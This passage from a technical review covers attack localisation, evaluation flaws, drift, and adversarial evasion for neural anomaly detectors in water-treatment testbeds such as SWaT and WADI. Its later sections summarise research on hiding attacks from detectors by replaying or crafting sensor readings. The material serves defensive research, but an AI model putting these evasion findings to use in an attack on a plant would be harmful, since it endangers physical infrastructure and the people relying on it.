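The timing of the alarm is part of the explanation. If the alarm comes a few seconds into an attack, most of the network's 50-step window still contains normal readings, so an attribution method has little evidence of the attack to use. If the alarm comes late, other parts of the plant have already reacted to the attack.

In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of the chemical sensor AIT504, and this shut down a reverse-osmosis sequence. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, once errors had built up elsewhere in the plant, and by then many channels looked abnormal.

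Attribution methods worked best on alarms that came 50 to 99 seconds after the attack started. LEMNA's average rank with the CNN was 0.12 for those alarms and 0.39 for earlier ones. But only 10 of the CNN's 103 detections came in that range, while 52 came earlier.

Fung and colleagues then gave every method a window that began at the exact start of the attack. LEMNA improved from 0.25 to 0.11 with the CNN and from 0.24 to 0.08 with the GRU, and became the best method for all three networks. Operators cannot use this setting during an attack because nobody yet knows when it began, but it could help investigators who go through stored data afterwards. With the same timing, LEMNA located attacks about as well when the CNN had missed them as when it had detected them, whereas raw-error ranking was much worse on the missed ones.

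### Attacks that are hard to locate

Every method had difficulty with valves and pumps that are either on or off, even with the ideal window. LEMNA's average rank was about 0.03 for actuators with continuous settings and 0.08 for sensors, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for on/off actuators. Fung and colleagues suspect this is because attribution methods treat on/off values as continuous. In the tank example, the saliency map measures what would happen if the pump were slightly less "on", which is impossible.

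Smaller manipulations and attacks on several components at once were also harder to locate. LEMNA's average rank was 0.07 for single-component attacks and 0.25 for multi-component attacks.

Slow attacks had the largest effect. In the chemical simulation, the team compared attacks that introduced a false value suddenly with attacks that approached it gradually. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the sudden attacks and 1,232 seconds to detect the gradual ones. LEMNA's average rank at the alarm went from 0.12 to 0.55, no better than a random order, while raw-error ranking went only from 0.08 to 0.15. The comparison covers just five cases, but it suggests that a slow attack can delay the alarm and make its explanation misleading.

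### Combining methods, and what operators thought

Since different methods fail in different situations, Fung and colleagues added their normalised scores together:

combined score = raw error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

β was 1 for sensors and higher for actuators, where attribution methods have an advantage over raw errors. The combination did better than each of its methods alone, including at the moment of a real alarm. It worked best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

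The team also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate hypothetical lists of suspect components from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten that omitted the attacked component 40% of the time, roughly the rate of raw-error ranking with the LSTM on SWaT, scored 1.57. At 20%, roughly the rate of the best combined method, the list scored 2.86, and at 5% it scored 4.29.

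Fung and colleagues conclude that their best method would be moderately useful. The seven participants gave an average rating of 2.43 to a list of all 34 channels in the survey's version of SWaT, which rules nothing out, and rated the combined method's ten-item list only slightly higher. They rated the raw-error list below the full list. Seven people's ratings of hypothetical outputs can't establish how operators would behave, but they suggest that a list has to be right far more often than those from current methods are.

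### Newer methods scored against known locations

Several later methods try to use the connections between components. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, fit a small model to the detector's responses to slightly altered inputs:

ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

The weight wᵢ measures what a component contributes by itself, and the product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures what two components contribute together. In the tank example, the product is the relevant term because the level and the pump produce the false prediction only together.

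The new method was scored against the known locations of the attacks. In SWaT attacks on several components, it ranked an attacked component first in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, but the LSTM had detected only eight such attacks. Over all detected SWaT attacks, the new method's average rank was worse than SHAP's (0.34 against 0.29), and both ranked the right component first only 6% to 7% of the time. On single-component attacks in WADI, SHAP ranked the right component first in 71% of cases and the new method in at most 56%. The comparison leaves out raw-error ranking, which had beaten SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of the alarm in the 2024 tests.

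Some attribution methods replace one reading with an arbitrary normal value. This can create a combination of readings that never occurs in the plant, and the network's response to it may mean little. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead look for three recorded normal windows in which all the other channels behaved similarly. They substitute the suspect channel's readings from those windows and measure how far the anomaly score falls. A large fall makes the channel a likely cause.

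The table gives the average share of attacked SWaT components that appear near the top of each list. The first row gives the share expected if 51 channels were ordered at random.

| Method | In first 3 | In first 5 | In first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP (a standard form of SHAP) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ShaTS (SHAP adapted to time series) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
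| Conditional attribution | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

This is a clear improvement, and it held for five types of detector. Yet a list of ten still omits about three in ten attacked components. The detector behind these figures had an F1 of 0.93, so accurate detection does not imply accurate location. Mishra and colleagues average over anomalous windows, whereas Fung and colleagues used the first alarm, so their results are not directly comparable. Mishra and colleagues also report that their method consistently found the right sensors in data from a working blast furnace, but those cases were process faults and artificial anomalies, not attacks.

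Naming the right part of the plant is an easier goal. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) reports that its predicted causes included the attacked SWaT subsystem in most cases. The test covered only attacks with a defined impact and predictable outcomes, and the researchers could not fully validate their assumptions about which subsystems affect which. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, describes a graph detector that uses only the plant's physical connections. It says the design enables attribution but gives no accuracy figures.

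### A plausible explanation can be wrong

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to its reader. It is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output, and *correct* if it names the component that the attacker changed. In the tank example, "the flow meter has failed, because the pump is on and there is no flow" is plausible. It is also faithful, since the flow meter's residual triggered the alarm, but it is not correct.

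Many evaluations do not test whether an explanation identifies the attacked component. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan and Singapura Ravi, 2025) generates altered readings that the detector would have classified as normal. It judges them by validity (whether the alarm disappears), sparsity (how few readings change) and distance (how small the changes are). In the tank example, switching the pump's reported status to "off" does as well on all three measures as correcting the level, although nobody tampered with the pump.

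Language models make the distinction more important because they write fluently whether or not they are right. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* gives GPT-5-mini a summary of the detector's evidence and of how each sensor normally behaves under the current pump and valve settings. In its example from SWaT, an attacker had forced open the valve MV101 and made a tank overflow. The model named MV101 and a pump, P101, as the main suspects. The valve was correct, but the paper illustrates diagnosis with only this case, while it scores detection on three full datasets.

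Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, require the model that raises an alarm to cite the numbered plant rules behind it. An operator can then check that the readings broke those rules. This protects against invented evidence, but a broken rule may concern a component that only reacted to the attack. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* tests faithfulness by altering the parts of a network message that the model cited. Those parts often influenced the model's decision, but the test does not check whether they identify the attacked device.

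*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) measures the gap most clearly, using 260 synthetic incidents in which a tank level or vessel temperature departed from normal. Conventional detectors decided whether the cause was a real process change, a faulty instrument or data corrupted on the way to the operator, and they were right in 90% of cases. Four language models then explained those decisions. Software accepted an explanation only if it stated the cause the detector had chosen, used numbers from the evidence and recommended a suitable check.

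The software accepted 1,296 of 1,300 explanations. The detectors had chosen the wrong cause in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents gave the same wrong cause. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations by hand and found 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence, so an operator would have had little reason to doubt the wrong explanations.

Without the detectors' verdict, the models identified the cause in 47% to 59% of incidents. These were small models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that run on one graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The study also covers only the type of cause, not which of many components an attacker chose.

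### What a formal proof adds

Formal methods can guarantee some explanations. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, take an image that a network has classified, such as a stop sign, and a dangerous alternative that the user chooses, such as a 60 km/h sign. Their software, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two. It then looks for the largest group at the top of this ranking for which a verifier can prove that

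lowest possible score for "stop" > highest possible score for "60 km/h"

when each pixel in the group changes by up to ε. The resulting explanation is a statement of the form "even if these pixels changed by this much, the network would still prefer 'stop' to '60 km/h'."

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on handwritten characters, traffic signs and one regression task, but not on plant detectors or attacks with known locations. A similar proof for a plant detector could show that an alarm would continue even if certain readings were somewhat different. This would establish how the detector behaves, but not which reading the attacker had falsified.

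Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) address a problem closer to the operator's in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. They adapt a formal theory of what counts as the cause of a particular event to explain why a whole system broke its specification. They offer one algorithm that favours the best explanation and another that favours speed. Explaining an attack that has not yet broken a specification would need a different starting point.

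### Reading the detector's internal computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by working out what its internal parts do, rather than from its inputs and outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, requires such an explanation to identify specific internal variables and causal pathways, predict behaviour on new examples, and survive tests in which researchers alter those variables. It warns that a rationale can sound plausible without matching the network's actual computation.

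No published study appears to have done this for a network that detects attacks on a plant or vehicle. The nearest work on sensor-like data concerns forecasting. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) examines Chronos, a large time-series forecasting model, with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into a larger set of simpler features. The paper found that the features with the greatest causal effect detect changes in the signal and are in the middle layers. It also reports that earlier mechanistic work on time-series transformers had covered only one small classifier. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) applies similar tools to another forecasting transformer and measures how changing its internal features affects the forecasts.

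The closest example within anomaly detection itself uses images. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) breaks down the difference between an image and its nearest normal match into features. A language model labels each feature as a real anomaly, a distraction or uncertain, and the software then strengthens the real anomalies and suppresses the distractions. A plant detector would need a comparable way to separate tampering from its knock-on effects. The networks that Fung and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards, so size alone should not prevent someone from trying this approach on them.

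### A test that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would measure whether operators find the attacked component in time. Researchers would first freeze a neural detector and its explanation software. A separate team would then attack a testbed. Besides the usual large sensor errors, the team would introduce gradual changes, manipulate on/off actuators and attack several components at once. The software would produce each explanation using only the data available at the time of the alarm, without being given the attack's start time. Researchers would count every missed attack as a failure.

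The researchers would randomly assign operators to one of three displays: the neural detector's alarm alone, the same alarm with a ranked list of components, or the alarms of a readable detector such as GeCo, which identify a channel directly. They would record how often each group isolated the right component before damage occurred, and how often a wrong explanation delayed an operator who would otherwise have found it. Some alarms should be false, because operators also need to recognise when there is no attack.

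If the group with the ranked list did as well as the group with the readable detector, the opacity of a detector would hinder the operator little at this stage of an incident. If the ranked-list group did no better than the group with only the alarm, the explanations would not justify using an opaque detector.

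## Whether detectors keep working when normal operation changes

Operators soon learn to ignore a detector that raises alarms all day, even if it explains each one well. A detector trained on normal operation runs this risk because normal operation changes. Pumps wear out, crews recalibrate sensors, and demand for water varies with the seasons. Lasting changes after training, known as drift, can push harmless readings over the alarm threshold.

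Published scores give little warning of this, and some common ways of calculating them make weak detectors look strong.

### How one hit can count as ten

Many papers apply *point adjustment* before calculating F1. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as detected.

In an invented example, a recording has 100 normal readings and one attack that lasts ten readings. The detector flags one of the ten attack readings and five of the normal ones, so its precision is 1/6, its recall 1/10 and its F1 0.125. Point adjustment counts all ten attack readings as detected because one was flagged, while the five false flags still count as five. Precision rises to 10/15, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.80, although the detector has raised the same alarms.

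*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a sensible reason for point adjustment, which is that an alert at any point in an attack may be enough for a timely response. Fung and colleagues count detected attacks on the same basis. But point adjustment credits a detector with every reading in an attack if it flags just one, while counting false alarms one reading at a time. In an example from the 2022 paper, the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

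Long attacks make the inflation extreme. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025), the longest attack in SWaT lasts 35,900 readings, or about ten hours. That is nearly two-thirds of all the attack readings. Suppose a detector ignores the sensors and flags one reading in a thousand at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in the longest attack, and it will flag about 400 normal readings. That one attack is enough to give it an F1 of about 0.79 with point adjustment, compared with 0.002 without.

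*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, drew attention to this problem by showing that random scores could match the best published methods. Kim and colleagues proposed applying the adjustment to an attack only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K at 20, the detector in the ten-reading example would get no extra credit, because it flagged only 10% of the attack.

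### What later benchmarks changed

Like the scores, some of the recordings were misleading. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined four popular collections: those from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, and a set of server measurements called OMNI. They found anomalies that were trivial to detect, unrealistically frequent, wrongly labelled or bunched near the end of the recording. A single line of code solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86.1%). In a record of New York taxi demand with five labelled anomalies, they found at least seven other events equally deserving of a label, so a detector could be penalised for correctly flagging them.

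Wu and Keogh did not examine SWaT, WADI or HAI, so their claim of triviality doesn't automatically apply to them. Boggia and colleagues tested a baseline that uses the size of each raw reading as its anomaly score. On a correlation coefficient where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.92 on the server measurements but 0 on SWaT. SWaT is still not a hard test of deep learning, because the four plain heuristics in SIMPLE reached an F1 of 0.78 on it.

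Later benchmarks fixed part of this. Wu and Keogh released the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each series contains exactly one anomaly. The TSB-AD benchmark from 2024 corrects inconsistent labels and places anomalies more realistically. *PaAno* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point-adjusted F1, but it also reports ordinary F1 and a version based on Kim's K% rule.

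The replacement scores can rate a detector with no skill almost as highly as the best real one. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran no-skill detectors on the UCR archive and counted how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single random attempt, this happened on 4% of the series for AUC and 2% for a score based on precision and recall. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the figures rose to 60% and 8%.

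Because each series has only one anomaly, a random detector can give that anomaly a high score by luck, and choosing the best of many attempts favors lucky results. Researchers do something similar when they train a network several times and report only the best run. Lyu did not test industrial attack data, but the same caution applies to any recording with few attacks. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it is still unclear which detection methods perform best, largely because researchers evaluate them badly.

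### An F1 of 0.99 and an hour of false flags a day

Yar, Lail and Shah (2026), in *ASTRO*, present a detector that combines a graph network, an LSTM and an attention layer, and uses reinforcement learning to choose the alarm threshold. It reached an F1 of 0.990 on SWaT, while the best of the eleven methods compared with it scored 0.83.

The test behind that result differs from normal use in two ways. The network trained on labelled attacks, whereas most competing detectors trained on normal data alone, and the team built the test set from equal numbers of attack and normal readings. A detector that flags every reading has an F1 of 0.67 on such a set, compared with 0.22 on the full SWaT test recording.

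To their credit, Yar and colleagues also ran the trained detector on a separate SWaT recording that contains 496,800 normal readings and no attacks. It flagged about 20,000 of them:

20,000 / 496,800 = 4.03%

At one reading a second, the recording covers 5.75 days, so the detector flagged about 3,500 seconds a day, or 58 minutes. If each unbroken run of flags raised one alarm, one-minute runs would produce about 58 alarms a day and ten-minute runs about six. Yar and colleagues count flagged readings rather than separate alarms, so the burden on an operator is unknown.

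In the balanced test, the detector flagged 80 of 7,989 normal readings, or 1%. Its false-alarm rate was four times as high on normal data from a different period. A gap like this would be expected if the detector had partly learned patterns specific to the days it trained on.

The higher false-alarm rate also changes the F1 score. Attacks make up 11.8% of the SWaT recording from which the team drew its balanced set. With a recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 4.03%, precision on such a recording would be about 0.77 and F1 about 0.86. At the same rates, in a plant where one reading in a thousand is under attack, only about one in 42 flagged readings would be a real attack.

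### A threshold for 1% that flagged 80%

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence on drift. The study used the stored residuals of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. GDN and FuSAGNet are graph networks, TranAD is a transformer, NSIBF combines a neural model of the plant with a statistical filter, and GeCo is a readable model.

These detectors turn residuals into alarms in different ways, so Shi and colleagues calculated one common score for all of them:

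score = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals at one moment, μ is their average during normal training, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much each residual usually varies and which ones vary together. The score measures how unusual the residuals are compared with those in the training period. Suppose the residuals of two unrelated channels have standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, and both are 0.4 away from their averages. The first channel adds 8 to the score and the second adds only 0.02, because a deviation of 0.4 is much rarer in the first channel.

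Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. The four neural detectors then flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of the normal readings from SWaT's later test period, while GeCo flagged 1.3%.

These percentages come from the study's common score and are not the detectors' own alarm rates. The common score rises sharply when a channel that was almost perfectly predictable in training becomes slightly less predictable. On HAI, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.19% with the common score but 0.51% with a scoring rule modelled on GDN's own. GDN's own rule might therefore have flagged far fewer SWaT readings. The result still shows that the networks' errors on normal data changed greatly between the two periods, while GeCo's hardly changed.

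The study does not identify what changed in the plant. GDN's common score on normal SWaT data rose during the recording to about 10,000 times its expected level. On WADI it jumped in a single step, and on HAI it stayed close to the training level. GeCo may have held steady because many of its equations describe local physics. If a plant pumps twice as much water, a tank's level still depends on inflow and outflow in the same way, but a network that has learned the usual daily pattern may predict badly. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

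A readable model can keep fitting normal operation well and still separate attacks from it poorly. On WADI, GeCo had an AUC of 0.675, compared with 0.886 for the neural NSIBF. GeCo's average precision across all thresholds was 0.099, barely above the 0.067 expected from random scores. GeCo looked better in the tests by Wolsing and colleagues, where it detected 79% of WADI's attacks without a false alarm. The two tests measure different things, because GeCo's own alarms depend on a running sum for each channel, which the common score leaves out.

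### Why updating is no simple cure

The obvious response to drift is to keep updating what the detector treats as normal. Shi and colleagues tested a limited form of this, leaving each detector's model unchanged and recalculating only μ and Σ every hour, using the residuals from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. They skipped the update if more than a fifth of the previous hour looked abnormal.

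Each cell below gives the AUC without updates, then the change when the guarded updates ran throughout.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814, −0.012 | 0.450, +0.335 | 0.889, −0.054 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848, +0.073 | 0.458, +0.316 | 0.897, −0.086 |
| TranAD | 0.428, −0.037 | 0.583, +0.204 | 0.907, −0.063 |
| NSIBF | 0.836, −0.002 | 0.886, −0.063 | 0.838, −0.013 |
| GeCo | 0.887, −0.369 | 0.675, −0.097 | 0.865, −0.003 |

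Updating improved three neural detectors on WADI, two of which had been worse than guessing, and all three ended well above GeCo. But it made most other combinations of detector and dataset worse, and it severely degraded GeCo on SWaT. Much of the decline on SWaT is due to the ten-hour attack, which fills most of a 12-hour window. The software therefore learns to treat the attack as normal, and the guard does not always prevent this.

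Across all 15 combinations, constant updates barely raised the mean AUC, from 0.751 without updates to 0.759. Shi and colleagues raised it to 0.809 by updating selectively. Their rule, which needs no attack labels, divides the typical hourly score by its expected level. The reference is updated if the result is above 10 and left alone if it is below 3. No combination fell in between. Of the seven combinations selected for updating, four improved and three declined slightly. The other eight would all have lost AUC with updates.

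The gain from selective updating is probably real but may be hard to reproduce in a working plant. The rule for deciding whether to update relied on the whole recording, which is not available while the plant is running. Shi and colleagues also set the rule's limits using the three GDN cases, though the advantage held on the other twelve combinations (0.805, compared with 0.759 without updates and 0.747 with constant updates). On recordings of faults in a distillation plant that runs in short batches, the rule recommended 17 updates, of which five helped and eight did harm.

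The study also compared alarms on SWaT at actual thresholds. Each cell in the next table gives the share of attack readings flagged, then the share of normal readings flagged. The middle column shows results for a detector that keeps the old μ and Σ but resets its threshold every hour from recent scores.

| Detector | No updates | Threshold only | Guarded update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3%, 79.6% | 16.4%, 10.4% | 35.1%, 1.3% |
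| FuSAGNet | 94.6%, 79.2% | 19.5%, 2.0% | 71.2%, 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4%, 78.3% | 1.0%, 2.2% | 7.1%, 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1%, 80.3% | 71.1%, 3.3% | 40.2%, 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8%, 1.3% | 16.2%, 0.7% | 5.2%, 1.2% |

Moving the threshold solved most of the problem for NSIBF. FuSAGNet needed a full update, after which it did about as well as GeCo did without one. None of the remedies worked for TranAD. An engineer who knew only that a detector was flagging 80% of normal readings could not have told which remedy it needed.

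Retraining the network can make detection worse even when it improves predictions of normal operation. In another test, Shi and colleagues added a small trainable part to GDN and trained it to predict normal HAI data better. Prediction error on normal data fell by 27.3%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall fell from 67% to 50% when they recalculated μ and Σ for the retrained model, but rose to 72% when they kept the old values. Engineers who retrain a detector therefore need to test its alarms again.

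New training data can also contain unnoticed faults. Boggia and colleagues trained a transformer on water-quality data with and without its labelled anomalies, which made up 1.43% of the readings. Including them lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.63 on the same correlation measure as before. No attacker was involved, but one could also contaminate the data deliberately. Leaving a detector unchanged can cause problems too. In the same data, two other neural detectors raised false alarms when the underlying trend changed.

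### Moving a detector to another site

A detector that monitors a physical process can rarely be reused at another plant without new training. A network built for SWaT's 51 channels cannot take WADI's 123 as input, and GeCo's coefficients for one tank are wrong for a tank of another size. Detectors that monitor network traffic are easier to reuse because most industrial networks share the same basic protocols.

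Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested whether such detectors still work on networks they were not trained on. They trained four small models on labelled traffic from one industrial testbed, Edge-IIoTset, and ran them unchanged on two other datasets: Gotham, which contains traffic from 104 connected devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. Three of the models were neural networks, and the fourth was a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that a person can read.

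The table gives F1 scores at each new network's natural share of attacks. The last row shows the F1 of a detector that flags everything, calculated from those shares.

| Model | Edge-IIoTset (home) | Gotham | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
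| Flag everything | – | 0.19 | 0.14 |

None of the models did better than flagging everything on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, and only the feed-forward network and the LSTM did on Gotham. The readable tree failed on both datasets, so its readability did not make it robust to changes in normal operation.

The cause was a shortcut in the training data. Earlier research had found that traffic detectors can memorise the port numbers (which indicate the service a message is for) that attackers happened to use in one dataset. Hakim and colleagues therefore replaced the numbers with four broad categories, but the models learned to rely on the categories instead. The tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port. The port was absent from 40.5% of attack traffic on the home network, but only 0.42% on Gotham and 0.09% on WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

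An engineer could have found this weakness before the move by reading the tree and asking whether the pattern would hold elsewhere. SHAP showed that the feed-forward network also relied mainly on port categories, which suggested a similar weakness. In this case, explaining an opaque model was about as useful as having a readable model. It is probably easier to find which features a model relies on overall than to find the one sensor behind a particular alarm.

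Training on examples from the new site helped some models. After Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled Gotham samples, the tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. The LSTM's F1 reached 0.59 with 2,961 samples but fell to 0.43 with 14,805, and the convolutional network never improved. The comparison favours the tree, because the team retrained it on the old and new data together but adjusted the networks on the new data alone. This training requires labelled attacks from the new site, which few operators have.

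The study is weaker evidence about detectors that learn a plant's physics. Its models had only 16 coarse inputs because the team could use only information recorded in all three datasets, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 lacked four of those inputs. The models also learned to recognise particular attacks, unlike detectors trained only on normal operation. An operator who trains a detector on site avoids the transfer problem but still has to deal with drift.

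### A year of operation as the test

The existing recordings are too short to show whether neural detectors cope with drift worse than readable ones. SWaT covers 11 days and WADI covers 16, too little time for the season to change or equipment to wear much. A convincing test would run for about a year at a working plant or a large testbed. Researchers would train a neural detector, GeCo and a set of plain heuristics on the same first few weeks of data, then run each with its own alarm rule.

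Each detector would run in two versions. One would stay frozen, and the other would update using only past data and a procedure fixed in advance. The plant's engineers would log every pump replacement, recalibration and schedule change. A separate team would stage the same kinds of attack early and late in the year, including slow ones that outlast the update window. The researchers would report results for every training run, not only the best, including the number of separate alarms per day, the attacks detected and the delay before each detection. Repeating the test at a second plant would show how many days of local recordings each detector needs before its alarms are usable.

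If the updated neural detector caught late attacks as often as early ones, with no more false alarms than GeCo, drift would be a poor reason to reject it. If GeCo kept its false alarms low but missed many more attacks, operators would have to decide how many interruptions to accept for each extra detection. If both failed after the first pump replacement, the update procedure would matter more than whether anyone could understand the model.

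## Whether detectors withstand deception and corrupted training data

Drift is unintentional, but an attacker can choose the changes that a detector is least likely to flag. In evasion, the attacker falsifies readings while the detector is running so that its score stays below the threshold. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the detector's training data so that a later attack looks like normal operation.

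Neural networks have a reputation for being easy to deceive, mostly because image classifiers can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker has less freedom to alter plant readings than pixels, because a tank's level, the flow into it and the status of its pump must be consistent with one another.

### How many sensors an attacker needs

The simplest way to hide an attack is to replay sensor readings from a normal day, which works if the attacker controls every channel. If the attacker controls only some, the detector receives, for example, yesterday's tank level with today's flow, and it produces a large residual if it has learned how the two move together.

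In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on BATADAL (43 channels) and WADI (82 in their version). Their main target was an autoencoder, a network that compresses readings into fewer numbers and rebuilds them. It raises an alarm when the rebuilt readings differ too much from the originals. The white-box attacker knew the model and its thresholds. The black-box attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning, and never queried it.

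| Attacker | Channels controlled | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | All | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| White-box | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Black-box | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay | Those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| White-box | Those of one controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | Those of one controller | 0.34 | 0.36 |

On WADI, an attacker replaying one controller's sensors hid almost nothing. In another BATADAL test, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 channels raised recall above 0.60, because the mismatches gave the detector more to flag. The single-controller result on BATADAL is an exception, so it also matters which channels the attacker controls.

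Correlations gave much less protection against attackers who took them into account. On WADI, a white-box attacker controlling just 4 of the 82 channels cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Keeping the detector secret did not help much either. A black-box attacker with 16 hours of normal recordings and control of every channel reduced recall to 0.24. The team also repeated five recorded manipulations on the live testbed, and the detector caught four without concealment and none with it.

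These attackers had a large advantage because they altered only the copy of the readings sent to the monitoring computer, so they could mislead the detector without disturbing the plant's controllers. An attacker who tampers with a sensor sends the same false value to both the detector and the controllers, and the controllers' reaction may reveal the attack.

### Deceiving a network and written rules together

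Many plants also have written rules that an attacker may have to satisfy. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this on SWaT with 23 rules that Adepu and Mathur had derived by hand. Their attacker knew every parameter of the neural detector and could alter the sensor and actuator values sent to the controllers. The attacker could check whether altered data passed the rules but could not see the rules themselves.

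Adding 1% noise to the sensor readings lowered the detector's accuracy from 89.4% to 52.4% and its recall from 0.86 to 0.53. With 10% noise and altered actuator values, accuracy fell to 28.8%, the result the study emphasizes. Recall in that test was still 0.84 but precision dropped to 0.12, so the larger change mostly caused false alarms. The 1% noise made the detector miss more attacks.

When the attacker ignored the hand-written physics rules, they caught 88% of the heavily altered data, which brought accuracy back to 86.1%. Accuracy fell again, to 39.6%, once the attacker could test against the rules and adapted the actuator values to pass them.

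Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise altered data. These were almost perfect when the noise matched their training examples. On SWaT, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on 10% sensor noise did no better than chance on 1% noise. On WADI, the same training transferred well. They did not examine whether the deception would let an attacker damage the plant.

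### Why a flexible model can miss a small, consistent falsification

A falsification is hardest to detect when it is small and resembles a normal change. *PIA* (2026), which presents a detector for water networks built from a short list of physical relations, attributes this to learned detectors mostly summarising the largest variations in their data. In a water network, these come from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off. A physical relation, such as how much a pump raises the pressure at a given flow, normally varies very little.

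Suppose, using invented numbers, that pressure after a pump changes by 10 m of water between night and day, and that a network predicts it to within 1 m. An attacker raises all the pressure readings after the pump by 0.5 m, as if demand had fallen slightly. The readings still agree with one another, and the prediction error stays within its usual range. But checking the pump's pressure rise against its flow could reveal the attack. If the rise at a given flow normally varies by only 0.1 m, the 0.5 m change is five times the normal variation. To evade this check, the attacker would also have to falsify the flow reading or the pressure reading before the pump.

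*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* adds that training an autoencoder to rebuild its input as accurately as possible can also teach it to rebuild slightly falsified input, which keeps the residual small. The paper instead proposes a statistical digital twin, a model of the plant that runs alongside it and computes an alarm score from a closed-form equation.

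The method fits linear equations to attack-free recordings. A Kalman filter uses them to predict the next readings, then corrects its estimate of the plant's state when the measurements arrive. The software takes the residuals from the last 60 readings and calculates their average μ̂ and their covariance Σ̂. It compares these with the normal covariance Σ, for p channels and a normal average of zero:

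score = ½ [trace(Σ⁻¹Σ̂) − p + μ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ̂ + ln(det Σ / det Σ̂)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the recent residuals follow the normal pattern exactly.

For example, the residuals of two channels may normally have a variance of 1 and no correlation. A falsification leaves both averages at 0 and both variances at 1, but raises the correlation to 0.8. A check on either channel alone would find nothing. In the equation, the trace is 2 and cancels p, the average term is 0, and det Σ̂ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The score is ½ ln(1/0.36), or about 0.51, which reflects the change in correlation.

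The statistical twin had slightly higher F1 scores than the neural detector TranAD, with 0.832 against 0.825 on SWaT and 0.615 against 0.602 on WADI. It took 0.12 milliseconds to compute each step on an ordinary processor, while TranAD took 75.3. In one stealthy attack on SWaT's water level, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds and TranAD after 88, but a single attack is weak evidence that it generally detects attacks sooner.

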